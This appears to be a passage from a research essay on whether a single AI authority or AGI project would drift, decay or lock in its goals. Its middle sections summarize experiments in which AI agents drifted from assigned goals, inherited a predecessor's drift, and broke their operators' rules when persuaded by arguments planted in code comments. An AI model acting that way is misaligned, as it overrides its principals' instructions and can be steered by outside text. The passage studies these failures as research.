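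Hanson thinks legal systems become tangled in a similar way, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Biospheres, by contrast, accumulate innovations even though every organism dies, and industries with many firms keep improving even though individual firms don't. Hanson asks, but doesn't answer, whether global governance resembles an open industry or a single aging firm, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to preserve it.

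Hanson's examples support different conclusions. A firm that grows more slowly is not necessarily getting worse, and he notes that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age. Most empires had neighbors ready to exploit their weakness. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then leveled off. That pattern looks more like settling at a lower level than like endless decline. Software may be the closest comparison for an AI authority, and there AI could help by rewriting tangled programs with little effort. Rewriting the rules on who controls the authority would be harder, because the people who benefit from those rules would have to agree.

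One participant in *A Brief Chat on World Government* was more definite than Hanson. He argued that only competition keeps large organizations from becoming dysfunctional. Without it, he said, they decline until they can barely survive, and then two simultaneous crises destroy them. For example, such an organization might survive a financial crisis or a military one, but not both in the same year. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of happening in any year, the organization has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year and a 63 percent chance of collapsing within a century.

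Others in the debate disagreed. One pointed out that the United States government hardly competes with other governments except militarily, and thought internal politics kept it stable. The reply was that if the country were alone in the world, its states would have less reason to stay together and more reason to grab what they could. Another commenter thought a single AI would be an exception, because it could watch for its own decay and correct it. Canadian National's record is some evidence against the most pessimistic view, but that railroad had a private rival to compare itself with, which a world authority would lack.

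An AI authority might also survive even if it performed very badly. Suppose its AI could make an hour of work worth $100, while people without it could produce only $40. The authority could waste almost 60 percent of the $100 before anyone did better by going without it. If progress raised the $100 to $200 and the alternative stayed at $40, it could waste almost 80 percent. The waste could grow from about $60 to about $160 an hour without users noticing, because their work would still be worth about $40 an hour.

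Hanson's later essay *Beware Competent World Govt* raises nearly the opposite worry. He had assumed that a world government would be too incompetent to last long. But he also invented futarchy, a proposed system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If futarchy works as well as he hopes, it could make a world government competent. Such a government might aim to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents pleased, and it could then block every rival while humanity dwindled comfortably toward extinction.

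Hanson makes the point more generally in *Dangers of Competent Governance*. He suspects that weak governments left a lot of room for competition between societies, which weeded out harmful customs. Competent governments would reduce that competition and make results vary more, because those with good goals would do much better and those with bad goals would get worse faster. He thinks this variation would be useful in the long run, since the better societies would prevail.

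That consolation requires many societies. Suppose competent government is equally likely to make a society better or worse by 10. Among 100 such societies, about 50 will do well, and the rest can copy them or lose ground to them. A single world authority has an even chance of turning out badly, with no better society to copy or to take its place. Greater competence therefore doesn't compensate for uncertain aims, and may make them more dangerous.

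### Do AI agents keep the goals they are given?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents keep to an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave them a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, each agent received news stories and emails that favored profit instead, though none ordered it to change its goal. Once an agent began to stray, it also received news that praised the new direction.

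Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80 percent of its budget into suitable stocks without the pressure and 60 percent with it, its drift score was 0.2. They tested four models, each on 20 random variations of the simulation.

When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. The two more capable models drifted most from the profit goal. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only one, and that they should ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift.

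In a harder version of the test, agents were instructed to pursue profit first, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then to switch goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought across 240 runs, including some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking before the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones. Norway's merged cement company had similar trouble giving up its exports.

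To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions can't explain much of the drift. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift rose as the nonsense replies accumulated. The agents seem to have been copying the pattern of their own past behavior. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

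Newer models resisted the pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found essentially no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini that had drifted for 30 quarters. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

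Sometimes the successor understood the goal and still didn't carry it out. In the version where the goal switched, several models put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but left the old money where their predecessor had invested it. When another test changed the instructions themselves after 15 quarters, Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

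Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where they had orders to put insured patients first but faced pressure to put the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from an agent that had strayed from its orders, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. How much drift a successor inherits therefore depends on the task.

Inherited drift matters most for a long-lived authority. An agent working on a single task soon finishes, and the next agent can start afresh. But in an organization, new agents rely on files left by earlier ones. If they treat the habits recorded there as instructions, drift can outlast every agent that contributed to it. Whether the drift then levels off depends on how much of what they inherit each successor corrects.

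The direction of drift may depend on a model's training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout. Some rules favored security or privacy, and others went against them. One of the latter required the agent to export customers' records without anonymizing them, under an authorized agreement. In some runs, code comments contained arguments for breaking the rule. They repeated each condition ten times.

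Agents mostly broke rules that went against security or privacy. When GPT-5 mini was given a rule that favored speed over repeated security checks, and code comments argued for the checks, it obeyed at first but was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. It never broke a rule to export raw records when there were no opposing comments, but broke it almost every time when there were. Agents generally followed the reverse rules, which told them to protect security. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception on privacy, where comments about the data's usefulness led it to export records it was supposed to anonymize.

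When an agent leaned toward security, it was acting on its trained preferences instead of its orders, as a manager with private interests does, even if many people would be glad of the result. So AI staff may still have the problem behind "dislike of effort", even if they never tire. The comments also worked somewhat like lobbying. If an authority's AI staff read millions of documents from outside, lobbyists would have a cheap way to reach the staff, and an argument that appealed to the staff's values could persuade them even if it was false.

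All three experiments were far from the conditions of a real authority. The agents faced simple choices between two goals set by written instructions, under heavier and more obvious pressure than most work involves. None of the experiments tested whether the values a model acquires in training change over years of use, and none used the most capable models of late 2026. They do show that drift in AI agents can be measured in an afternoon, much faster than economists could measure it in a railroad.

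### Could an AI authority hold its goals fixed?

AI might also make an organization's goals more stable than those of any human institution so far. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution built on AGI could pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Human institutions change because their members die, forget and reinterpret what the founders meant. A digital mind need not die, and an authority could keep exact copies of one that understood the founders' intentions.

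The storage is the easy part. Suppose an authority keeps copies of a file in separate places, each copy has a 1 percent chance a year of an error at a given point, and a program repairs them every year by majority vote. With three copies, the vote gives the wrong answer when at least two have the error, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies, the probability of error is about 0.00001, and each further pair of copies divides that by roughly 30. The authority could also consult the stored mind on hard questions, restart any working system that had drifted, and use loyal AI to prevent rebellion. Finnveden and his colleagues assumed that the founders could give AI the goals they intended and that no outside power could overthrow the institution. They argued that such stability would be possible but did not argue that it would be desirable.

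Their argument is simplest if a system's goals stay separate from everything it learns. An authority could then update the knowledge and protect the goals. If the two are tangled, it can restore the old goals only by discarding what the system has learned since. A restarted system could catch up by reading its predecessor's notes, but Menon and colleagues' experiments suggest that it might pick up the goal drift along with the knowledge. The authority could ask the original version of the system to check the notes first, which would work as long as that version could understand a world that had changed greatly since its creation.

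Preserving the founders' goals perfectly would also preserve any errors in them. Every copy would contain the same errors, and every vote would confirm them. The harm could grow even if the goals never changed, as the sugar cartel's losses grew under fixed rules.

Founders could try to avoid this by telling the authority to correct its own goals. They would then have to say what counts as a correction and what counts as drift. How much freedom to allow depends on how often each would happen. Suppose that in any century, an authority with bad goals has a 10 percent chance of correcting them, and one with good goals has a 2 percent chance of spoiling them. In the long run its goals will be good for a share of the time equal to

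chance of correction / (chance of correction + chance of spoiling) = 10 / 12

which is about 83 percent. Founders who have only a 70 percent chance of being right should leave the goals open to change. If spoiling were as likely as correction, the share would fall to 50 percent, and the same founders would do better to lock their goals in. Nobody knows these probabilities. Competition and outside criticism are among the things that might make corrections more likely than mistakes, and a monopoly authority would have less of both.

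### One project or several?

MacAskill's plan for an international monopoly on AGI rests largely on the benefits of being able to slow down. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western project with several on racing, security and the concentration of power, and concluded that it was very unclear which would be better.

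A single project would have no Western rival to race against. But teams inside it might still race each other, and governments could instead use regulation to restrain several companies. Competition also has some safety benefits. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expected centralization to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much.

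Merging Western AI projects could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Pooling the West's computing power might speed up the work, and the merged project could use the longer lead to be more cautious. But China might centralize too, and bureaucracy or a loss of innovation might slow the Western project down. Leaders who had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it hard to pause.

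A single project could also be either more or less vulnerable to theft. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would be a more tempting target and might provoke attacks sooner.

The argument about power is more one-sided. With one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, including any attempt to build AI with a secret loyalty to a few people. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public and would work more closely with the American government. Its designers could include markets and checks on its power, but Hadshar and Davidson warned that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. The strongest reply is Shleifer's argument that competition can destroy good conduct, since a monopoly can keep some promises more easily.

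They tentatively guessed that centralizing would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They said they could be wrong if, for example, it was impossible to protect several projects from theft, or regulation failed to restrain racing. They also thought that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement mattered more than the number of projects.

The research on X-inefficiency adds most to the question of whether a single project would be well run, which Hadshar and Davidson treated briefly. Suppose management quality follows a bell curve across four possible projects. A single project chosen at random will on average have average management, while the best of the four will on average be one standard deviation better. Among Backus's concrete plants, a difference that large meant perhaps 31 percent more output, though AI developers may differ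 by more or less. But if four equal developers merged, they would have four times as much computing power as any one of them. The merged project could therefore be ahead for years even with mediocre management, and its lead would make the mediocrity hard to see.

One of Hadshar and Davidson's designs would limit the damage. The central project would only train the basic models and test them for safety, and it would have to share nearly state-of-the-art versions with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Those companies would be yardsticks for one another and would have reason to complain about a poor model. But the central project's work, which has the greatest consequences, would still have no yardstick, because the companies could not show whether another developer would have trained a better model.

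### What surrounded the monopolies that economists studied

Every monopoly in this research operated alongside outside markets. Petrobras bought its platforms at international prices. Even the Soviet bloc, which tried to do without markets at home, used averages of world prices to set what its members charged one another. An authority that controlled all advanced AI would have no outside price for its most important product.

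Petrobras and Eskom also depended on courts, banks and police that they did not run. If judges and investigators came to rely on an authority's AI, they would be less independent of it than of an oil company. The missing prices and weaker courts suggest that a monopoly AI authority could become worse than the monopolies economists have studied. The possibility of repeating and recording its staff's work suggests the opposite, and there is no good way to weigh these considerations against each other.

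The records also cover short periods. The one for sugar, among the longest, covers 40 years. If economists had followed 20 protected organizations for 40 years each, or 800 years in total, and none had abandoned its aims, they still could not rule out a risk of about 3/800, or 0.4 percent a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an organization has a 14 percent chance of abandoning its aims within 40 years and a 98 percent chance within 1,000. A reassuring record over decades would therefore be almost no evidence about the time spans Finnveden and his colleagues had in mind.

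Calendar time may also be the wrong way to measure drift, because some drift builds up with each decision. For example, programmers add one more exception to a program, or an agent copies one more bad example from the files. If AI staff made as many decisions in a week as a ministry makes in a year, an authority could go through the equivalent of the sugar cartel's 40 years in 40 weeks. An annual audit would then cover as many decisions as the ministry makes in 52 years.
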